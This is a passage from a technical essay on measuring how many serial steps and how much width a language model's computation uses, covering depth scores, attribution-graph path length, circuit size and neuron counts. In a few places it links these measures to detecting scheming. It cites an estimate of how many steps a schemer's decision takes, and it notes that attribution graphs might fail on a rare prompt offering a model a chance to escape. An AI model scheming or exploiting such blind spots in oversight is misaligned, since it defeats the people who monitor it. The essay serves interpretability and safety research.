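so each doubling of the length took about five more layers. The formula can't be used for short chains, because at ten reorderings it gives about zero layers. By the same fit, though, a six-layer network handles about 23 reorderings. The whole difference between two and ten steps can therefore fit within six layers in a network trained for the purpose.

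Results on graphs suggest even smaller differences. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while searching a graph. Three layers are enough for 2 steps, five for 5 and seven for 10. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), attention can triple the range at each layer, so one, two and three layers would be enough for the same distances.

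Networks do learn this kind of method. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph. They changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, and reconstructed the computation from those. At the position of each point in the graph, the network stored a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. If point 1 leads to 3 and point 3 leads to 5, one merge records that 1 leads to 5. Later merges can join longer paths, so the reachable distance can double at every layer. This method accounted for almost all of the examples they analyzed in the trained models, but not for those in an untrained one.

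The network in this study often merged smaller sets than it could have. Kim, He and colleagues explain that it had more layers than it needed, so it did not need to be efficient. A network with spare layers may therefore use more than the minimum, and its measured depth need not follow the logarithm.

The network also expanded the sets for every point in the graph at once, regardless of which path it was asked about. It did about the same amount of work for a two-step path as for a ten-step path, but the two-step answer could be ready several layers sooner. A measure of overall layer activity, such as cosine similarity, could therefore stay flat as paths get longer, even though the answer becomes readable at later layers. Researchers should measure when the particular answer becomes available.

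*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) predicts that if a network combines reorderings in pairs, a probe should be able to read the correct state for the first 2 positions after one layer, the first 4 after two layers, the first 8 after three, and so on. This doubling is more specific than a single depth score, because a general shift toward later layers would not produce it.

### When the facts are in the weights

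A family story gives all its relations in the prompt, but questions like those in MQuAKE require facts the model learned in training. To find the instructor of Jennifer's teacher, the model has to identify the teacher before it can look up the instructor. It could in principle combine "teacher" and "instructor" first, but the result would be a table covering every possible person, whereas two family relations can combine into a single word like "uncle".

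Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts of this kind. In a model that had learned four-hop questions, they replaced the stream with the stream from a question with a different first person in the chain. This had the largest effect in the first layer. Replacements that changed the second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and those that changed the third or fourth mattered in still deeper layers. These effects all occurred at the last position before the answer, where the depth score is least likely to detect them.

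Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the size of the stream and H the number of attention heads. The bound assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person the question starts from, and it holds only for some sets of relations. It grows in proportion to k, but it is very weak for real models. With 16-bit numbers, a stream of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't rule out answering a four-hop question in one layer. The patching results are much stronger evidence that these models use more layers for more hops.

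The same distinction applies to Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer's decision takes at least ten steps. Ten steps may fit into four rounds if they can be combined in pairs, but they may take ten successive lookups if each one needs a stored fact that depends on the previous conclusion.

### Which null results remain informative

The flat results on HellaSwag, GSM8K, AIME24 and MATH count against the broad claim that harder text makes a model shift all of its processing to later layers. They are weak evidence about whether depth measures rise when a task needs more serial steps, because a rise of a few layers on a few tokens would be hard to detect with metrics that differ from one another by 15 layers.

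The flat result on MQuAKE is more informative, because each hop should add a lookup. But the result may still reflect the model's limits more than the measure's. Yao and colleagues needed 100 times as much training data for four hops as for two on their larger dataset, so a pretrained model may never have learned to chain many facts in one pass. Csordás and colleagues also used random questions, some of which the model may have been unable to answer.

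A model may also answer without following the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer to a multi-hop question is often decodable in the same layer as the intermediate facts or an earlier one, and that this becomes more common with more hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became decodable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact did at the subject's position. The readout may explain some of this, since it can miss a fact in an unfamiliar format. But if the model uses a shortcut, a depth score that stays flat as hops increase is correct, and the hop count overstates the steps the model takes.

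The most informative null result comes from the residual erasure test on arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that pretrained Llama models handle later steps in deeper layers. When they applied the same test to small models they had trained from scratch on arithmetic, all of them used more depth for later steps. The test can therefore detect the effect, which makes its absence in Llama more meaningful. However, they judged this by inspecting a handful of problems, and erasure doesn't show when a network uses the numbers.

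They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. The combined measure of how layers affect later tokens suggested that the fine-tuned model used significantly more depth. But on individual problems, the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the erasure test showed no significant difference. A summary measure can therefore rise or stay flat whether or not the chain of steps gets longer.

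Real differences may also be small in large pretrained models. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* finds that prediction error falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. If most of an 80-layer model works this way, a chain that takes five more layers would change a whole-network measure only slightly.

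## Path length in attribution graphs as a count of steps

The measures so far use the layer as their unit, though a layer may contain a whole step of reasoning or none. An attribution graph instead shows which interpretable features were active on a single prompt and how much each one contributed to the others. A researcher can follow the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and count its edges.

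### How to build an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained transcoders, which take the same input as an MLP and learn to reproduce its output with only a few active features. A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer and can help reconstruct the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP.

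The imitation is imperfect, and errors accumulate when transcoders replace all the MLPs at once. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To match the original exactly on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoders' errors as fixed error nodes. They also freeze the attention weights, and the factors by which the network rescales the stream, at their values from the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the result behaves identically to the original only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

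Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input, through the stream or through attention heads. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2, and each unit adds 1.5 to the input of "say Austin", a feature that promotes the token "Austin". The edge then has a weight of 3. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this sum exceeds a threshold. The graph also has nodes for the input tokens and the likely output tokens.

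### Averaging over paths

To calculate path length, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node. If "say Austin" receives 3 from "Texas" and −1 from another feature, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The matrix A holds these shares. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the matrix power Aᵏ gives the combined strength of all paths with exactly k edges. The influence of paths with up to l edges is therefore

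P(l) = the sum, over all input tokens, of the token-to-output entries of A + A² + … + Aˡ

and the mean path length is

Σ k × (P(k) − P(k − 1)) / P(max)

where P(0) is zero and P(max) is the influence of paths of every length.

Suppose the output gets 40 percent of its input directly from the token "Dallas" and 60 percent from "say Austin". "Say Austin" gets all its input from "Texas", which gets all its input from the token. The direct path has one edge and the other has three, so the mean path length is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. Adding a second "Texas" feature that merely repeats the first lengthens the longer path to four edges and raises the mean to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8, though the network has done no new reasoning.

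The mean also falls when a short route becomes stronger. If the direct route's share in the original graph rises from 40 to 70 percent, the mean drops to 1.6, but the other chain still has three edges. Serial depth depends on the longest chain needed for the answer, which an average over parallel routes can't show. The calculation also ignores signs, so it counts two routes that cancel each other out.

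Error nodes lower the mean further. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward from the output ends when it reaches one. Long paths lose more influence this way than short ones because errors can enter at more points. If "say Austin" and "Texas" each get 20 percent of their input from error nodes, the strength of the three-edge path falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384, while the direct path stays at 0.4. The mean falls from 2.2 to about 2.0. The share of influence that still reaches a token, 0.784 in this example, is the graph's replacement score.

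### One model, two path lengths

For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a mean path length of 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The figures appear beside graphs of one analogy prompt, and it is unclear whether the averages cover only that prompt or a larger set. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference of 1.4 edges comes from the transcoders.

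Repeated features account for much of the difference. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct completion is "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces this chain with features in layer 1, because each can write to all later layers.

The repetition probably keeps the Copenhagen signal from shrinking relative to the rest of the residual stream. In many models, including this one, the stream grows from layer to layer, and the network rescales it before each layer reads it. A signal of size 1 makes up 10 percent of what the next layer reads when the stream has size 10, but only 2.5 percent once the stream has grown to 40, unless later layers have amplified it. Amplification uses neurons in several layers but adds nothing to what the model has computed.

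The cross-layer graph may still be less accurate in one respect. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents the mechanism.

Path length therefore depends on both the model and the dictionary. One extra step on a route that carries 10 percent of the influence would raise the mean path length by only 0.1, far less than the gap between the two dictionaries. Comparing a sincere model with a schemer, or with a model like the hidden-goal one that Lindsey and colleagues traced, would require dictionaries of the same type that reconstruct both models equally well.

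The nodes can also be the model's own neurons, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does. A graph with every neuron has a replacement score of 1 because it includes all of the MLPs' output. But it also includes every neuron that repeats earlier work, so amplification still inflates the path length.

### The Dallas question in full

Lindsey and colleagues labeled the features active on the Dallas prompt by looking at other texts that activate them. They then manually grouped features with similar roles. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". A shortcut leads from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

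Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

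Replacing "Texas" with "California" made the model produce "Sacramento", which is the best evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger signal.

These experiments don't show how much of the answer normally depends on the two-step route. To suppress a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. A strong enough "California" signal could also override a shortcut that normally contributes a large part of the answer.

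The number of edges also differs from the number of lookups. The route through "Texas" has four edges: from the token to the "Dallas" features, then to "Texas", to "say Austin" and to the output. Only the middle two correspond to looking up a fact. The route from the token "capital" through "say a capital" also has four edges, though recognizing that the answer should be a capital requires no fact about Dallas or Texas. A control prompt that mentions Texas directly should need one edge fewer than the Dallas prompt, and this difference estimates the extra lookup better than either total does.

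### When the model works out the intermediate answer

The graph shows that "Texas" contributes to "Austin", but studies of other models disagree about whether the intermediate answer comes first. In Yao and colleagues' study, small models worked through the facts in order, whereas *Layer-Order Inversion* found that the final answer was often readable no later than the intermediate facts. The Dallas graph suggests how a model can show this inverted order and still use the intermediate fact, because a shortcut can make "Austin" readable early and the route through "Texas" can strengthen that answer later.

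The model sometimes seems to skip the intermediate answer. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence that it first worked out the banana's color and then compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Some attention heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check 18 + 5 = 23 without first computing the sum. A researcher who assumed two steps, computing the answer and then comparing it, would have predicted too long a path.

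In other cases, a feature can't be computed in one step. Suppose a feature should be active when two digits add up to 5, and each digit contributes a fixed amount to its input. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are above the feature's activation threshold, at least one of the last two is too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues use this argument to explain why they found intermediate features on the prompt "36+59=". One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5.

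The steps in an attribution graph may depend on the dictionary used to build it. In a joint report by several research groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point to evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables instead. A transcoder can reproduce the model's outputs while breaking a continuous calculation into separate cases, so its intermediate features need not match the steps of the original calculation.

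### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information attention moved, but not why a head attended to one position rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph shows a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but omits the step that selected it.

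Kamath and colleagues recovered it by breaking down the attention scores. A head's score for two positions is a product of their vectors. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and the largest terms show why the head attended where it did. They found that some heads first use the word before "Sally" to mark it as the name of an aunt. Later heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to a name marked this way. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the later heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names.

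To get this effect, they had to change about 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that in the unfrozen model, other heads take over when the main ones stop attending to "Sally", much like the backup heads in GPT-2.

On multiple-choice questions, the original graph leaves out the most important part of the computation. The model answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, and the graph traces this answer to the token "B" in the options. The new method showed that heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the answer. Error nodes hid much of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

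This repair gives every path from a token to the output the same length, whatever the question. An edge in the original graphs can combine many routes through chains of several heads. To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues place features in the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so every path must cross every layer. Path length becomes informative again only after someone merges the features that merely carry information forward.

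Another approach adds nodes for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) shows the Dallas question traced this way. The method comes from the research team OpenMOSS, and Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features, now supports it for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention node comes with the pairs of features that explain where it attends. An added node can turn one edge into two, so path lengths from these graphs aren't comparable with those from the earlier graphs.

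*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces paths through the attention heads and MLPs of the original model, without transcoders. The method starts at the output and divides the credit for it among these components, then among the components that fed them, until it reaches the input tokens. It can trace both the information a head moved and why the head attended where it did. On the "Mary and John" type of sentence, it recovered the three known connections between groups of heads in GPT-2 small. The paths don't depend on a dictionary, but they do depend on the rule for dividing credit, and Chen, van Stein and Plaat test six versions of that rule.

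### Long paths are the least reliable

With 10 million features, the cross-layer graphs of the 18-layer model average a replacement score of 0.61, and the per-layer graphs average 0.37. This means that in the per-layer graphs, 63 percent of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Newer dictionaries raise the score only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which lets the number of active features vary between layers, raised it by 0.04 over a version with a fixed number per layer.

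Errors are worst on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. A rare prompt that offers a model a real chance to escape might cause the same problem.

The graph may also describe a different mechanism from the one the model uses. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in the local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40 percent of the squared size of the effect. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, so predictions about a long chain are less trustworthy than predictions about a single edge.

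Individual graphs did better in another test, which used 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first changed the second. But this test held MLP outputs fixed over a short range of layers after each removal and didn't let attention change. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku.

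### Comparing graphs across problems

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt, while a speed-prior argument concerns its behavior over many. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) compared graphs on a larger scale by building one for each written reasoning step of Llama 3.1 8B and training a classifier to recognize incorrect steps from the graphs' properties. On arithmetic, the classifier rated an incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a correct one 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative method.

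The layout of the paths contributed little to this result. The classifier still reached 91 percent without measures such as the graph's density and connectivity, and 88 percent without the strength and influence of individual features. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57 percent on GSM8K, compared with 70 percent for one trained on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues were looking for errors, not counting steps, so path length might still track the number of steps. But graphs evidently differ between kinds of problem, so comparisons of path length should use closely matched prompts.

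Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, build such a comparison into the search for paths. They trace GPT-2 small on a text that requires a certain skill and on two altered versions that don't, and keep only the paths that appear for the original text but not for the altered ones. Removing these paths changed the predicted token in almost all samples, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. They conclude that simpler skills sit in shallower layers. This follows partly from the skills they chose, because one skill, repeating a pattern from earlier in the text, includes another, retrieving the previous token.

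### Counting only the steps that pass a test

Merging repeated features would remove the largest known distortion in path length. Suppose a path runs from a token through seven Copenhagen features and one Denmark feature to the output. This path has nine edges, but merging the Copenhagen features into one node leaves three. If the Copenhagen and Denmark groups reinforce each other, the merged graph contains a loop, and the count should include the step from one to the other only once.

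Deciding which features to merge is harder. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single "say 'during'" feature was active on all of them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically and found no method that worked in every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they behave across a set of related prompts. This should help distinguish copies of a feature from features that compute something new from it.

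Researchers should then test each remaining step in the original model. If the graph shows a chain from A to B to C, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because with attention frozen the experiment largely repeats the linear calculation behind the edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the informative result is whether C and the output also change.

A further experiment on the Dallas prompt could test whether "Dallas" affects "Austin" through "Texas". A researcher would suppress "Dallas" while holding "Texas" at its normal activation. If "Austin" then loses almost no probability, the effect normally passes through "Texas", which counts as a step. If the drop is still most of what it was when "Texas" could change, most of the effect takes the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" or some other route that bypasses "Texas". The test should also let attention change, as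 it can in normal use.

The longest chain that passes these tests is a better estimate of serial steps than the mean path length, because parallel shortcuts don't shorten it. It can still be too low if attention or error nodes hide some of the steps. It also doesn't show whether the model could reach the same answer in fewer steps.

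## Circuit size and active-feature counts as measures of width

A behavior that takes few steps can still use much of a network, because each step may need many neurons or features. Researchers usually measure this by finding the behavior's circuit, a subset of the network's components that is enough to reproduce the behavior, and counting the components in it.

Suppose only the components in a set C run normally, while researchers replace the output of every other component with, for example, its average over many prompts. Let F(C) be the network's score on the behavior in this condition and F(M) its score when intact. Then

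circuit size(τ) = the number of components in the smallest C for which F(C) ≥ τ × F(M)

The ratio F(C)/F(M) is the circuit's faithfulness. If the intact network scores "Austin" 4 points above "Sacramento" and τ is 0.9, the circuit has to score "Austin" at least 3.6 points above "Sacramento".

Circuit size depends on both width and depth. A circuit of ten neurons has a size of ten whether the neurons run in parallel or in sequence. To measure width alone, researchers would have to count the components at each stage.

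### How researchers find circuits

The most direct automated method tests one connection at a time. It replaces what one component passes to another with the value from an altered prompt, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, with about 11,600 connections among them, the input and the output. Each test takes a forward pass, which, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, led researchers to estimate the effects from gradients instead:

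estimated effect = (patched value − original value) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with the activation, and one backward pass computes it for every connection. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. If raising an activation from 0 to 1 leaves the score unchanged until the activation passes 0.5 and then adds 4 points, the estimated effect is 0 but the true effect is 4.

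A third method searches over all the components at once. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give each component an on/off switch and train the switches to minimize a combination of task error and the number of components left on. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so during training they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve.

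### A circuit of 26 attention heads

The best-known circuit in a language model completes the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it backward from the output by hand and found 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. The full model gives the correct name an average lead of 3.56 points, and the circuit's lead differs from that by 0.46 points, so its faithfulness is 87 percent.

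The 26 heads are 18 percent of the model's heads but only 1.1 percent of the combinations of a head and a token position. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so a full count would add an unknown number of their neurons.

A simpler circuit, with about half as many heads, came within 0.1 points of the full model. It leaves out the eight backup heads and two heads that make the correct name less likely. By the definition above, the circuit size is therefore at most about 13. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because they also wanted completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The larger circuit did better on this when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a targeted search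 found sets whose removal made the larger circuit differ from the model by up to 3.09 points, so even its 26 heads are probably not all of those involved.

### Smaller circuits in models with sparse weights

Circuits in ordinary networks are large partly because the networks spread a concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to use more neurons than necessary for a concept.

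They compared these models with ordinary ones on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the correct continuation. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well, and the ratio was similar at other target losses.

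One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. A single neuron that reads one number from the stream and writes to one counts as three nodes here, because the read and the write each count as a node.

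Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues describe it with 7 nodes and 4 connections, after merging some redundant parts by hand and leaving out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. If their description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause errors. These errors occurred in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that the ordinary models use a similar method with more components.

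The 16-fold difference shows that circuit size depends heavily on how a network encodes its concepts, as well as on what the task requires. The models with the smaller circuits also need 100 to 1,000 times as much total compute as ordinary models of the same ability, so a small circuit doesn't mean that the model uses little compute. The sparse models do make it possible to count a finer unit, the individual weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

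### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test one by one for the smallest circuit, and probably no shortcut works for every network. Suppose a network gives the right answer as long as at least one component from each of several overlapping groups is intact. Its smallest circuit is then the smallest set with a member in every group. Finding such a set is called the minimum hitting set problem, and most computer scientists believe no fast method solves it in general. The smallest circuit in a particular trained network may be easier to find.

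The same idea gives a lower bound on circuit size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for small groups of components whose joint removal breaks a behavior. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group. In the four-layer network with two copies of the Texas lookup, the groups are layer 3 alone and layers 1 and 2 together, so no working circuit has fewer than two layers. In some experiments, the circuit was exactly as large as the lower bound, which proves no smaller one exists. But the fastest search stopped at larger circuits, and the method that came closest to the true minimum was the slowest.

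Greedy searches, which remove one component at a time, can also end at different circuits depending on the order of removal. Suppose a network can produce an answer through component A alone, or through B and C together. A search that removes A first must keep both B and C, giving a circuit size of two. A search that removes B first can then remove C, leaving only A and a circuit size of one. When the components have nearly equal effects, random variation between prompts may determine which is removed first.

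The faithfulness score depends on how the circuit is tested. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices in how researchers ablate part of a network, such as whether to remove components or connections and what to put in their place. Seven earlier studies each combined these choices differently. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, consists of particular connections between heads, but they tested it by keeping whole heads. Information could then also flow through connections outside the circuit, which makes the test easier to pass.

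The replacement values also determine what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, so heads that process the grammar don't need to be in the circuit. Gao and colleagues averaged over general training text, so their circuits have to supply more of the context. The difference between 26 heads and 12 nodes therefore doesn't show which task is harder.

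### One graph, four sizes

The size of an attribution graph depends on how much researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output through all paths, then keep the most influential ones until they account for a chosen share of the total influence. They show the results for one prompt, an acronym that the 18-layer model has to complete. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for.

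| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The number of nodes changes almost ninefold, although the model, prompt and dictionary stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8 by default and say they chose their thresholds arbitrarily, by hand, to keep the graphs manageable.

Fixing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of threshold can change which of two behaviors has the higher count. Suppose behavior A has 10 nodes with 8 percent of the influence each and 200 nodes with 0.1 percent each, while behavior B has 50 nodes with 2 percent each. At a threshold of 0.8, A has 10 nodes and B has 40. At 0.95, A has 160 and B has 48. A single count can't show that most of A's influence comes from a few strong nodes and the rest is spread over many weak ones.

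### Counting active features

A simpler measure of width is L0, the number of features active on each token, averaged over many tokens. Ameisen and colleagues report an L0 of 88 for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This difference is not enough to conclude that Haiku does 2.7 times as much computation in parallel, because the Haiku dictionary was three times as large and still reconstructed its model less accurately, with an error of 21.7 percent compared with 11.5 percent.

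L0 also depends partly on the researchers' choices. They train a dictionary with a penalty for active features, and a stronger penalty lowers L0. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues raised the penalty with dictionary size because L0 would otherwise have increased. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, which had given interpretable graphs in early tests.

Some dictionaries fix the number of active features. In the joint report by several research groups, Lindsey and colleagues describe TopK dictionaries, which keep only the K most active features in each layer. If K is 20, the count is 20 per layer for both a nursery rhyme and a number theory problem, so it doesn't distinguish them any better than the number of operations does. A variant fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so individual tokens can use more or fewer features. The count can differ between behaviors only with this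 variant or with a dictionary trained with a penalty.

Larger dictionaries often split a general feature into several specific ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for Texas, and a larger one might have separate features for its cities, politics and sports teams. If the Dallas prompt activates all three, the count rises from one to three without any change in the network. If it activates only the cities feature, the count stays at one. In one acronym graph, the group that promotes D as the first letter contains six features, while the group that promotes A as the second letter contains one.

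### Neurons as a unit that nobody has to choose

Neurons are part of the network itself, so counting them doesn't depend on a dictionary. The usual objection to using them as units is that one neuron serves several unrelated functions, but Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this is mostly wrong if each neuron's positive and negative activations are treated separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these neuron halves had one main function and about 7 percent had two related ones.

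Working in Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

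Circuits made of neurons may also be manageable in size. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a common type of dictionary. This conflicts with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoders did substantially better than neurons on sparsity, accuracy and interpretability.

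Other researchers are not persuaded that neurons are good units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and says that the 90 percent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

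Even if the hypothesis is right, researchers have to decide which neurons to count. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model on every forward pass, which raised the error in predicting text by only 2.9 percent. But they left one expert that processes every token untouched. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that if the count includes that expert, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 percent is enough for the same error. All three figures use the same unit, model and allowed error.

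inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So a larger model uses less of its width or more, depending on whether one looks at the share or the number. These counts also cover everything that goes into predicting a token, including grammar and topic, and a single behavior would need a circuit of its own.

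Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A fact that a program could store in one table entry may therefore have a wide circuit, even when every neuron in it is easy to interpret.

### Lookup tables are wide and algorithms are deep

Two ways of adding numbers can rank differently by width and by depth, like lookup and search in Hubinger's argument. A network could store every sum in a table, with one neuron for each pair of numbers. Or it could add the digits column by column and pass on the carry, as people do on paper. The first column needs 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits, and each later column needs 200, because there may or may not be a carry. A standard transformer can't run the same layer twice, so each column needs its own neurons.

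| Digits in each number | Table: neurons | Table: steps | By column: neurons | By column: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 | 300 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 500 | 3 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 1 | 700 | 4 |

The table needs a far larger circuit than the column method but less serial depth. On any one problem, the table activates a single neuron, while the column method activates one per column. A count of active neurons, or an attribution graph for a single prompt, would therefore make the table look like the smaller computation in every respect. The other 9,999 neurons of the two-digit table still take up room in the network, but they appear only in a circuit that has to work for all the problems.

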